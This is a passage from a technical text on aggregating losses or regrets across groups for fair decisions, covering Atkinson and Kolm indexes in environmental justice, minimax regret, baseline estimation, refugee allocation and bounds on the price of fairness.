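Researchers in environmental justice, the study of how pollution and its health effects fall on different social groups, ran into this problem when they applied Atkinson's formula for incomes to pollution or health risks. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, trace the practice to a 2006 paper by Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, losses of 1 and 3 have an equivalent loss of 1.87, below their average of 2. Evening them out would raise the equivalent to 2, so a regulator who minimised it would prefer the uneven losses. Maximising it instead would favour the even losses, but also more pollution.

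Some researchers used the reciprocal of the risk instead, so that higher values were better. Sheriff and Maguire show that the score then still rewards uneven risks whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 2. The US Census Bureau's usual values for income, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, are all in that range. At exactly 2, the score depends only on the average risk.

Another approach replaces the risk of death with the chance of survival. When everyone's chance of survival is close to one, the inequality index can be smaller than the rounding error, even if one group faces several times the risk of another. Maguire and Sheriff's *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* likens this to measuring inequality among billionaires whose wealth differs by a few dollars.

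Sheriff and Maguire correct the exponent for harms to $1 + \varepsilon$, which is $p$ in the notation used here. This makes their inequality index the same as Kitagawa and colleagues'.

This correction does not answer every objection. In *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012), Cox argued that using such indexes for mortality risks is neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethical, partly because they ignore the scale of the risks. Suppose two people face risks of death of 0.001 and 0.0002, and two others face risks of 1 and 0.2. Both ratios are five to one, so the index is the same, about 0.20 at $p = 2$. But in the second case one person is certain to die, and it seems odd to call the two cases equally unequal.

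### Kolm's absolute measures and the exponential form

Kolm proposed measures of inequality that respond to differences instead of ratios. They ignore a constant added to everyone's outcome, whereas Atkinson's index ignores a constant that multiplies it. For losses, the equally distributed equivalent is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{t} \ln \left( w_1 e^{t L_1} + \dots + w_g e^{t L_g} \right),$$

where a larger $t$ means more aversion to inequality. As $t$ falls to zero the formula approaches the average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. Economists call this the Kolm-Pollak form, and machine learning researchers often call it a tilted loss.

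Adding the same constant to every group's loss can change how the power form ranks two options. At $p = 2$, a loss of 2.2 for both groups is better than losses of 1 and 3, which have a power mean of 2.24. If every group also bears a background loss of 10, the options become 12.2 for both groups and losses of 11 and 13. The uneven losses now have a power mean of 12.04, so they rank as better. The exponential form ranks the two options the same way with or without the background loss. A planner who doesn't know the background loss, or doesn't think it should matter, has a reason to prefer the exponential form.

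The exponential form also gives consistent answers whether we measure errors or accuracies. Sheriff and Maguire call this the mirror property and prove that the exponential form has it and the power form does not. At $t = 5$, option A in the earlier example has an equivalent error of 0.202 and an equivalent accuracy of 0.798, which add up to one. Option B has 0.18 and 0.82, so it is better on both scales.

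The drawback is that $t$ depends on the units. At $t = 2$, option A is better, with an equivalent error of 0.172. If an analyst converts the errors to percentages without dividing $t$ by 100, option B is better. The exponent $p$ has no units, so a planner can compare $p = 2$ across problems, but not $t = 2$.

The exponential form also gives some marginal weight to a group with zero loss, whereas the power form gives it none when $p > 1$. With the regrets in the mentoring programme, mentoring everyone would be the best choice under the exponential form for any $t$ below about 4, so a small concern for inequality would not require turning anyone away.

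Sheriff and Maguire tested the exponential form on a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal to limit formaldehyde from pressed wood, using the agency's model of fatal cancer risk for 296 million people. Without the rule, the average risk was 1.43 cases per million for Hispanic people and 1.14 for white people. The equally distributed equivalents were higher, at 1.58 and 1.26, because risk was uneven within each group. The proposed rule lowered the equivalent by 0.074 for Hispanic people and 0.051 for white people, narrowing the gap. These results held for lower and higher values of $t$. The five racial and ethnic groups rank in the same order by average risk alone, so the example illustrates how to use the form but doesn't show that it changes a decision.

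Among formulas that add up a separate score for each group, only the plain average always ranks outcomes the same way after every group's loss is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant. Using a curved score therefore requires choosing between comparing losses by their ratios and comparing them by their differences.

### Ranks and the worst-off group

A score based on ranks can order outcomes the same way when every group's loss is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant, but only by dropping independence of unaffected groups. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes the rank-based score behind the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality. This score is an equally distributed equivalent that weights each income by its inverse rank. For losses, the group with the largest loss gets the most weight,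 and the weights fall as the losses get smaller. With three groups of equal size, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

Suppose a decision affects groups X and Y but not group Z. Option 1 gives X and Y losses of 2 and 6, and option 2 gives them losses of 4 and 5.

| Loss of group Z | Gini score, option 1 | Gini score, option 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 7.67 | 2 |

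Group Z's loss is the same under both options, but it determines which one is better because it changes the ranks of X and Y. Option 1 is better in both cases under the power form at $p = 2$. Sheriff and Maguire consider the Gini coefficient particularly unsuitable for environmental justice, because an analyst cannot combine results for separate groups into a result for the population. Others may think inequality is unfair partly because of how many people are better off than you. For them, group Z is relevant, and dropping independence is reasonable.

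The maximin rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and for losses it becomes minimax. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society. Minimax requires no exponent or group weights, and it ranks decisions the same way whether performance is measured by error or accuracy. However, it treats losses of 1 and 3 as no better than losses of 3 and 3, and it prefers losses of 2.99 and 2.99 to losses of 0 and 3.

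### Axioms for regret

For a fixed set of options, regrets are non-negative numbers like losses, so the same requirements lead to the same power mean. Economists have also justified aversion to regret directly. In 2008, Takashi Hayashi derived a family of regret-averse rules that includes minimax regret and a smoother rule that gives large regrets more than proportional weight. Jörg Stoye compared several sets of axioms for minimax regret in 2011. Both worked on choice under uncertainty, where the regrets belong to possible states of the world instead of groups of people.

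These theories have to give up a common requirement of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that if someone prefers A to B, adding an option C that they do not choose should not make them prefer B to A. Regret breaks this requirement because a new option can lower the best loss that a group could have had. Consider three options for two groups of equal size:

| Option | Losses | Regret if only A and B are available | Regret if C is also available |
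|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 |
| B | 4 and 3 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 10 and 0 | – | 8 and 0 |

At $p = 2$, the power mean of regret is 0.71 for A and 1.41 for B when only these two are available. Adding C raises the scores to 2.83 for A and 2.55 for B, so B becomes the best option, even though C has the worst score, 5.66. With or without C, A is best under both the plain average and the power mean of losses at $p = 2$.

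A defender of regret can reply that C is relevant because it shows that the second group could have had no loss at all, which strengthens that group's complaint against A. This reply is convincing when C is a real option, but weaker if C is unaffordable, illegal or so harmful to the first group that nobody would consider it. In that case, whoever lists the options can change the decision by including C. A planner who uses regret should therefore decide which options count before comparing them, and explain why.

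### The levelling-down objection

Critics of equality often point out that a society can remove a gap by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. It is a serious problem for a planner who minimises only the gap between groups. For example, if two groups have losses of 1 and 3, raising the first loss to 3 lowers the inequality index at $p = 2$ from 0.118 to zero.

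The power mean rises from 2.24 to 3, so the power objective counts the change as worse, as it does at every finite exponent. The objective is monotone, which means that its score gets worse whenever one group's loss rises and no other group's loss falls, however small the group and however low its loss. Minimax scores both outcomes 3, so it does not rule out levelling down, although a planner can break such ties by choosing the outcome with the lower average loss.

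A defender of the objection could reply that the score still contains an inequality index, so levelling down is better in one respect. But the same ranking can be interpreted without inequality, because the sum of powers scores each group's loss without comparing it with any other group's. On this reading, the planner does not care about gaps as such but gives more priority to reducing larger losses. Parfit called this the Priority View, and philosophers now usually call it prioritarianism. The Gini score can't be interpreted this way, because a group's weight depends on its rank.

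The more practical objection is that the power form can accept a large harm to one group in return for a small gain to another. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 1 and 3, and a new decision would lower the second group's loss to 2.9. The table shows how high the first group's loss could rise before the power objective rejected the new decision.

| Exponent p | First group's highest acceptable loss | Harm accepted per unit of gain |
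|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 16 |
| very large | approaches 3 | approaches 20 |

At $p = 10$ the first group's loss can rise by 1.65 to lower the second group's by 0.1. This is not levelling down, because the second group gains, but many people who reject levelling down would reject it too. Group weights also matter. If the second group is 10% of the population, then at $p = 2$ the first group's loss can rise only to 1.03. But the first group has nine times as many people, so the total harm is still almost three times the total gain.

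The protection against levelling down applies only to how the objective ranks decisions, so a trained model may still level down if training fails to find the best decision. If the objective uses regret, the protection also requires the list of options to stay fixed. If the planner in the three-option example withdrew A and C and kept B, the regret score would fall from 2.55 to zero, even though both groups' losses would stay the same.

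## Choosing what to raise to the power when groups differ in difficulty

The requirements that lead to the power mean apply to both losses and regrets, so they don't determine which one a planner should raise to the power. The choice matters most when some groups are harder to serve than others, and the better choice depends on what makes them harder to serve.

### Why a group's loss is high

Suppose a hospital trains one model to predict heart disease, and its predictions are much worse for one group of patients. There are four possible reasons, and several can apply at once.

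| Reason | In the hospital | What would lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Patients with identical records turn out differently | Nothing, given those records |
| Too little data | The model saw few patients from the group | More records from the group |
| Missing information | The group's patients never had a useful test | Running the test |
| A shared decision | One model for everyone suits other groups better | A different shared model, or separate ones |

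*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the recorded information. Bias comes from systematic differences between the model and that classifier. Variance comes from chance differences in the training sample, so it can be larger for small groups. If two groups have different amounts of noise, a model without new information can have equal expected error rates for them only by having more bias or variance than the best classifier, which makes its predictions for at least one group worse than they could be.

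The parts are hard to tell apart in practice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are defined in terms of the best possible classifier, which researchers usually don't have, so they often can't estimate either directly.

Missing information alone can make a group's outcomes hard to predict. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, invented a population of patients and varied only which tests each group had taken. For patients with two very noisy tests, the lowest possible loss was 1.01, only slightly better than the 1.10 from a forecast that ignores the tests. For patients with all four tests, it was 0.15.

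The categories can overlap. In an example from *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019), one group's true values average 1, and those of a second group, half as large, average 4. Everyone's measurements contain the same amount of random error, which flattens the fitted line and pulls predictions towards the population average of 2. The average prediction error is therefore twice as large for the second group, whose mean is twice as far from 2. These average errors can look like the result of missing information, because exact measurements would remove them, but also of a shared decision, because fitting a separate line for each group would remove them too.

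Diana, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design*, study an investment firm that offers a few portfolios to many customers, each of whom has a limit on how much risk to take. Customers get the best portfolio on offer within their limit, and their regret is the return they lose compared with a portfolio built for that exact limit. Regret therefore comes only from sharing portfolios. Cautious customers earn little under any arrangement, so a firm that compared groups by their returns would prioritise them even if they already had the portfolio that suited them perfectly. Diana and colleagues instead minimise the largest average regret of any group.

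A planner can use an aggregation rule, such as the power mean, only to choose among the available decisions. The rule can help trade one group's loss against another's when they share a decision, but it doesn't reduce noise or supply more records or tests. It can still help the planner decide where to gather more records. In *Uncertainty and the Social Planner’s Problem*, Cousins estimates how much one more record from a group improves the estimate of the power mean. The gain is larger for groups with more weight, fewer records and a wider margin of error. It also depends on the ratio of the group's loss to the power mean, raised to the power $p - 1$, which is the same factor that sets the group's marginal weight.

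### An easy group and a hard group

Take two equally large groups, A and B, that share a setting $x$ between 0 and 1. Their losses are

$$L_A = 0.1 + x^2, \qquad L_B = 1 + (1-x)^2.$$

Group A's loss is lowest at $x = 0$, where it is 0.1, and group B's is lowest at $x = 1$, where it is 1. Moving $x$ a given distance from a group's best value raises the loss by the same amount for both groups, so they differ only in difficulty and in their best value of $x$.

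| Rule | Setting x | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Power 2 on loss | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Power 3 on loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Minimax on loss | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any power on regret | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The regrets are $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$, and both equal 0.25 at $x = 0.5$. Because the two curves are symmetric about that point, every exponent above 1 gives $x = 0.5$, as does minimax regret.

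Raising raw loss to a power moves the setting in B's favor because B is the harder group. Near $x = 0.5$, a small increase in $x$ raises A's loss as much as it lowers B's. At $p = 2$, each change is weighted by the group's loss, so the reduction in B's loss counts 1.25/0.35, or about 3.6, times as much as the increase in A's. Most of B's loss of 1.25 is the fixed 1 that no setting can remove. Changing only that fixed number would change the weight on B and therefore the chosen setting.

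| B's difficulty | x, power 2 on loss | A's loss | x, minimax on loss | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A given change in $x$ has the same effect on B's loss in every row, but from the first row to the last, A's loss almost doubles at $p = 2$ and triples under minimax. Once B's difficulty reaches 1.1, minimax picks the setting that minimizes B's loss, because B's loss is then at least as high as A's at every setting.

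Whether the objective should favour group B, which has the higher loss, depends on what the loss measures. If it measures ill health or poverty, a planner who gives priority to the worse off has a good reason to favour B, whatever the cause. If it measures forecasting error, and B's error is higher because its outcomes are noisier, favouring B makes forecasts worse for group A and improves them little for B.

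### Minimax regret

Researchers who want a model to perform well across groups or conditions often minimise the largest raw loss. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for using regret instead. In their example, one group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecaster must predict either 0.3 for both groups or 0.6 for both, and the loss is the squared error.

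| Forecast | Loss, steady group | Loss, random group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax on raw loss selects a forecast of 0.6 over 0.3 because the highest group loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. Choosing 0.6 lowers the random group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21. The random group's loss includes 0.25 of noise that no forecast could remove. Minimax regret selects 0.3. With equal group weights, a moderate power on raw loss also selects 0.3, since the power mean switches to 0.6 only when $p$ is above about 5.4.

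*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) describes the same drift in simulations. When all groups were equally noisy, minimax on raw loss and minimax regret gave the same model. As the noise became more uneven, the raw-loss model moved towards the noisiest groups and its largest regret rose substantially, while the minimax-regret model did not change.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret makes the worse choice. The table uses their numbers, with 0.01 in place of a quantity they leave arbitrarily small.

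| Option | Losses of the two groups | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 and 0.4 | 0.51 and 0 |

Minimax regret selects option 2 because its largest regret is 0.5, compared with 0.51 for option 3. Option 3 would cut the second group's loss from 0.9 to 0.4 and raise the first group's loss by only 0.01. Agarwal and Zhang think option 3 is arguably right, and minimax on raw loss selects it. Raising regrets to a power of 2 also selects option 3, since the sums of squares for options 1, 2 and 3 are 0.36, 0.50 and 0.26. Minimax regret chooses poorly in this case because it depends only on the largest regret, and using a moderate power avoids the problem.

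### What regret leaves out

Regret leaves out the loss that no model could avoid with the data available for a group. In Konti and colleagues' invented population, one model had a nearly perfect regret of 0.02 on the patients with two very noisy tests, although its predictions for them were little better than if it had ignored the tests. With all four tests, the same patients could have had a loss of 0.15, about 0.88 lower than the loss they had.

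In a real hospital, patients may lack tests because they live far from a clinic or because doctors took their symptoms less seriously. A planner who subtracts the resulting baseline builds past neglect into the standard. The same happens when a group is hard to serve because nobody collected enough data about it.

The choice between losses and regrets also affects how a planner values improvements. Suppose collecting better data would cut group B's difficulty from 1 to 0.5. At $x = 0.5$, B's loss would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, and the power mean of the two losses at $p = 2$ would fall from 0.92 to 0.59. The power mean of the regrets would stay at 0.25, because B's baseline would fall by as much as its loss. A planner who judged projects by regret alone would therefore see no reason to collect the data.

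One remedy is to include more options in the baseline, such as running the missing tests. The regret then includes loss that the hospital could have avoided. But the planner has to decide which options are realistic, and that choice can change the decision, as in the earlier three-option example. In the two-group example, banning settings of $x$ above 0.6 raises B's lowest achievable loss from 1 to 1.16, and a power of 2 on regret then selects $x = 0.44$ instead of 0.5.

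Regret also ignores how well off the groups are to begin with, because it compares each group only with itself. In the mentoring programme, the group with better labour-market prospects had the larger regret.

### Estimating the baseline

A planner rarely knows a group's lowest achievable loss, so the baseline is usually an estimate. Konti and colleagues estimate it separately for each group:

1. They split the group's training records into five parts and set one part aside.
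2. They choose among 14 candidate models, using a second round of splitting within the other four parts.
3. They train the chosen model on those four parts and measure its loss on the part they set aside.
4. They repeat this for each of the five parts and average the results.

The second round of splitting matters because choosing and scoring a model on the same records makes the baseline look too low. With the second split, the estimate is on average no lower than the best loss the candidates could reach. It can still be too high, which would understate the group's regret. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with fewer records.

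Errors in the baseline change the decision. In the two-group example with a power of 2 on regret, underestimating B's baseline by 0.2 moves the chosen setting from 0.5 to 0.56, and overestimating it by 0.2 moves the choice to 0.42. Overestimating the baseline also makes B's estimated regret negative at some settings. The planner has to count these negative values as zero, as this calculation does, because they make no sense in a power objective.

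Konti and colleagues prove that only the spread of the errors in the baselines matters for minimax regret, so the best decision doesn't change if every baseline is wrong by the same amount. This isn't true of a power mean with a finite exponent above 1, because adding the same constant to every group's regret can change how it ranks two options. Anyone who raises regret to a power therefore needs baselines that are accurate in absolute terms as well as relative to each other.

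Konti and colleagues compared versions of their model that differ only in whether they subtract the baseline before finding the worst-off group. The results were mixed:

- In the invented population, where the true difficulties are known and far apart, subtracting the baseline cut the largest regret from 0.51 to 0.39.
- In a US national health survey, the groups' baselines were close together, between 0.24 and 0.28, and the two versions did about equally well.
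- In data on 920 heart patients from four hospitals, subtracting the baseline raised the largest regret from 0.197 to 0.276.

In the third case, the margin for uncertainty had lowered the baseline of a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.24 to 0.08. The comparison of regrets is doubtful because they depend on the same unreliable baselines. On raw loss, the version that subtracted the baseline did slightly better for the worst-off hospital, 0.558 against 0.589.

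Their breast-imaging data show that a group's estimated baseline can be high because the group has few records, even if it isn't harder to serve. One group has three kinds of image but only 65 records, and its estimated baseline is 0.90. Another has two of those three kinds and 73,040 records, and its estimated baseline is 0.62. If the patients were alike, the group with more kinds of image could not be harder to serve. The patients may differ, but 65 records are probably too few to train a good model.

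Planners can sometimes remove noise without estimating a baseline. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* describes a method that first trains a model in each population on all the available variables. It then scores a shorter list of variables by how well a smaller model reproduces the first model's predictions, rather than the actual outcomes. For squared error, the loss on actual outcomes is exactly the sum of noise and a part that depends on the list, so scoring against predictions removes the noise. The method needs the first model to be accurate in every population, which is least likely where data are scarce.

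### Comparing each group with its own best option

When groups compete for limited places, a group's best option isn't obvious. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two towns with 50 places each. In town 1, 90% of group A and 20% of group B would find work. In town 2, the figures are 70% and 10%. Both groups do better in town 1, but it has room for only half of the refugees.

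| Rule | Share of town 1 places for B | A's employment | B's employment | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | 0% | 90% | 10% | 50 |
| Power 2 on regret | 20% | 86% | 12% | 49 |
| Proportional share | 50% | 80% | 15% | 47.5 |
| Power 2 on unemployment | 100% | 70% | 20% | 45 |

The second row measures regret against a place in town 1 for everyone, which the two groups can't both have. The third uses one of the benchmarks that Freund and colleagues discuss, which requires each group to do at least as well as it would if it got a share of every town's places proportional to its size and assigned them in the best way for its members. In the last row, using raw loss gives every place in town 1 to group B, mainly because most of B would be out of work in either town.

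Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, promise every group a result close to its own best option. In their setting, a language model can give several responses to a question, and it learns what people like from one comparison per user. A lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the responses. Each group's benchmark is the single lottery that would give its members the highest average benefit. The group's distortion is the benchmark's benefit divided by the benefit that the group actually gets, so 1 means that the group does as well as its benchmark. As the amount of data grows, the method guarantees that the distortion of every listed group is at most about

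$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, so each group gets at least 92% of its benchmark. At $\beta = 4$ it is 2.07, or about 48%. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the distortion approaches 1 at any $\beta$.

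Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using simulated comparisons. Averaged over many runs, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one lottery for everybody. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave 1.12.

The method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to and being able to respond accordingly. That removes much of the loss from sharing a decision, but the mentoring official couldn't do the same because they can't use SES. The benchmark also depends on which options are allowed. Brodkey and colleagues only allow lotteries within a set distance of a reference lottery. If that distance is zero, everyone gets the reference lottery, even if they all dislike it, and every group's distortion is exactly 1.

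### Improvement against regret

Instead of measuring how far a group falls short of its best option, a planner could measure how far it has risen above its worst. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, prove that the two approaches conflict. For each person, improvement is the benefit received minus the benefit of the worst service, and regret is the benefit of the best service minus the benefit received. The two add up to the most that the person could gain:

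$$\text{improvement} + \text{regret} = \text{best} - \text{worst}.$$

Averaging over each group gives the theorem. An allocation can equalise both average improvement and average regret only if the groups have the same average possible gain. If these averages differ, and for each group there is an allocation that favours it on improvement, then some allocation favours one group on improvement and the other on regret.

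Mashiat and colleagues applied this to 3,375 households that received one of three kinds of homeless service. They measured benefit as the estimated chance that a household would not need such services again within two years. The average possible gain was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children. If an allocation gave each group half of its possible gain, improvement and regret would both be 3.5 points for households without children and 2 for those with children. This allocation would favour households without children by improvement, but households with children by regret. Equalising improvement at 2 points would leave regrets of 5 and 2. The actual allocation also favoured one of these groups by improvement and the other by regret.

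A power objective has the same problem. At the half-and-half allocation, raising regret to a power above 1 gives more marginal weight to households without children, while raising improvement, which the planner would maximise, to a power below 1 gives more marginal weight to households with children.

Changing from differences to ratios can reverse the result again. In one of Mashiat and colleagues' simulations, three services give one group average benefits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another group 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63. If the services go to people at random in equal numbers, the average improvement over the worst service is slightly larger for the second group, at about 0.11 compared with 0.10 for the first. As a multiple of the worst service's benefit, the average benefit is larger for the first group, at about 1.5 compared with 1.28 for the second.

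### Scaling by a baseline

Ratios have a strong effect when difficulties are far apart. In the two-group example, dividing each loss by the group's difficulty gives $1 + 10x^2$ for A and $1 + (1-x)^2$ for B. Minimizing the plain average then gives $x = 0.09$, a power of 2 gives 0.13, and minimax gives 0.24. All three are far below 0.5 because an extra loss of 0.1 doubles A's loss but adds only 10% to B's. Dividing by difficulty therefore works like giving the easy group ten times the weight, and it changes the decision even at $p = 1$, where subtracting the baseline changes nothing.

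*Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* divides by a different baseline, the loss of a prediction that uses no information about the person, and scores a model by the share of that loss it removes. This makes sense when populations' outcomes are on different scales, since a population with large outcome values would otherwise dominate the objective. But it doesn't treat noisy populations fairly unless the method also removes the noise, because even the best model can remove only a small share of their loss.

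Agarwal and Zhang divide each group's regret by a number that is larger when the training data represent the group poorly. They do this so that the error margin of the most poorly represented group no longer applies to every group, which gives groups with good data tighter guarantees. But the guarantees become looser for poorly represented groups, which may be the ones the planner wanted to protect.

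### Which measure to use

Raw loss is the better choice when it measures how people fare on a common scale and a bad outcome matters whatever its cause. It is also better when missing data or past neglect explains much of a group's difficulty, and when the planner is deciding whether to invest in reducing that difficulty. Regret is better when the difficulty is mostly noise, the planner can defend the list of options, and each group has enough data for a reliable baseline. Scaling by a baseline is suitable when the groups' losses come in different units or sizes and only proportional changes are comparable, but not when any baseline is close to zero. If the cause of the difficulty is unknown, the planner can calculate the decision with both raw loss and regret. If the two decisions are far apart, the planner needs to find out why the hard group is hard before choosing between them.

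## How much average performance the objective can give up

The price of fairness is the average performance that a planner gives up by using the power objective instead of the plain average. It is sometimes zero, and its upper bound depends on the exponent and the size of the smallest group.

### When the price is zero

If one option is best for every group, every exponent selects it, because no other option gives any group a lower loss or regret.

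The objective also gives up no average performance if each group can have its own decision. It is then a sum with a separate term for each group, and giving every group its best decision makes every term as small as possible. An official who could use SES would mentor the low-SES pupils and nobody else, whatever the exponent. This holds only if one group's decision doesn't limit another's options. The refugee groups in the earlier example don't meet this condition, because they competed for the same places even though they could go to different towns.

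The loss in average performance therefore comes from sharing a decision or a limited resource. Sometimes the planner cannot tell the groups apart in time. Kitagawa and colleagues mention doctors who must treat sepsis before laboratory results come back. In other cases, one action physically affects several groups. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) studies where to install scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a coal-fired power plant's sulfur dioxide emissions. The wind carries a plant's pollution to many places, so one scrubber affects the health of both poor and better-off communities. Even a regulator who knows exactly who lives where cannot choose a separate level of pollution for each group.

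### Two general limits

Let $w$ be the smallest group weight, $A(d)$ the average loss under decision $d$, and $H(d)$ the highest group loss. The power mean lies between them, so $A(d) \le M_p(d) \le H(d)$. It also cannot be too far from either:

1. *From the average.* Each term $w_i L_i^p$ equals $w_i^{1-p}(w_i L_i)^p$. Since $p$ is at least 1, $w_i^{1-p}$ is at most $w^{1-p}$. The sum of the $p$-th powers of non-negative numbers is at most the $p$-th power of their sum, and the sum of $w_i L_i$ is the average. Taking the root gives $M_p(d) \le (1/w)^{1-1/p} A(d)$.
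2. *From the highest loss.* The worst-off group's own term is at least $w H(d)^p$, and the other terms are not negative. Therefore $H(d) \le (1/w)^{1/p} M_p(d)$.

Now let $d_1$ be the decision with the lowest average, $d_p$ the one with the lowest power mean, and $d_\infty$ the minimax decision. Because $d_p$ has the lowest power mean,

$$A(d_p) \le M_p(d_p) \le M_p(d_1) \le (1/w)^{1-1/p} A(d_1),$$

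$$H(d_p) \le (1/w)^{1/p} M_p(d_p) \le (1/w)^{1/p} M_p(d_\infty) \le (1/w)^{1/p} H(d_\infty).$$

The first line limits how far the average loss can rise above its lowest possible value. The second limits how far the worst-off group's loss can rise above the lowest that minimax could achieve. Both hold for any list of options and any non-negative loss, including regret.

| Exponent p | Two equal groups: average | Two equal groups: worst group | Ten equal groups: average | Ten equal groups: worst group | Smallest group 1%: average | Smallest group 1%: worst group |
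|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 4.64 | 2.15 | 21.5 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.07 | 7.94 | 1.26 | 63 | 1.58 |
| very large | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The two factors multiply to $1/w$, so a higher exponent improves the guarantee for the worst-off group by the same ratio as it weakens the guarantee for the average. The two factors are equal at $p = 2$.

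Some problems come arbitrarily close to these limits. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 1 and 0 under one option and 0.70 each under another. The power mean at $p = 2$ is 0.707 for the first option and 0.70 for the second, so the planner picks the second. This raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.70, a factor of 1.40, just under the limit of 1.41.

The same construction works for any exponent and any smallest group. If 1% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has none, the power mean at $p = 2$ is 0.1. A planner would rather give everybody a loss of 0.099, although this raises the average almost tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.099. The limit on the worst group's loss is just as tight. If two equal-sized groups can have losses of either 1.41 and 0 or 1 each, a planner at $p = 2$ narrowly prefers the uneven option, which leaves the worst-off group 41% above its minimax loss.

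### Why the price is usually smaller

The bound is tight only if the average-optimal decision $d_1$ puts all of its loss on the smallest group. If $d_1$ spreads the loss more evenly, a smaller bound applies. The chain of inequalities above gives $A(d_p) \le M_p(d_1)$, and $M_p(d_1)$ is $A(d_1)$ times one plus the inequality index of $d_1$. The proportional increase in average loss is therefore at most that index. For example, if $d_1$ gives two equal groups losses of 1 and 3, the average loss rises by at most 11.8% at $p = 2$. A planner can calculate this bound before optimizing the power objective.

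The tight example also has only two options. Choosing the even one improves the power mean by 1% but worsens the average by 40%. That seems a poor exchange, but the planner has no intermediate option unless a lottery between the two is allowed. The best lottery at $p = 2$ chooses the uneven option with probability 48%, which gives expected losses of 0.84 and 0.36 and an average of 0.60 instead of 0.70.

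Lotteries halve the limit in general when $p = 2$. Write $x_i$ for group $i$'s loss under the best lottery and $y_i$ for its loss under the average-optimal decision. Moving the lottery slightly towards that decision cannot improve the score, so

$$\sum w_i x_i (y_i - x_i) \ge 0, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \sum w_i \left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2} y_i\right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4} \sum w_i y_i^2.$$

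The average of $x_i - \tfrac{1}{2} y_i$ is at most its root mean square, so the average loss under the best lottery is at most halfway between the average and the power mean of the average-optimal decision. The average loss therefore rises by at most half the inequality index. For two equal groups, this lowers the general limit on the increase from 41% to 21%.

The mentoring programme comes very close to this limit. Mentoring everyone has an inequality index of 0.36 at $p = 2$, so average regret can rise by at most 18%, and it rises by 18%. The average gain per pupil falls by 12%, because the same change is a smaller share of the gain than of the regret. The rise in regret is near its limit because mentoring everyone leaves one group with no regret and the other with all of it. This is often the starting point for regret objectives, since a decision that is best for one group gives that group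 zero regret.

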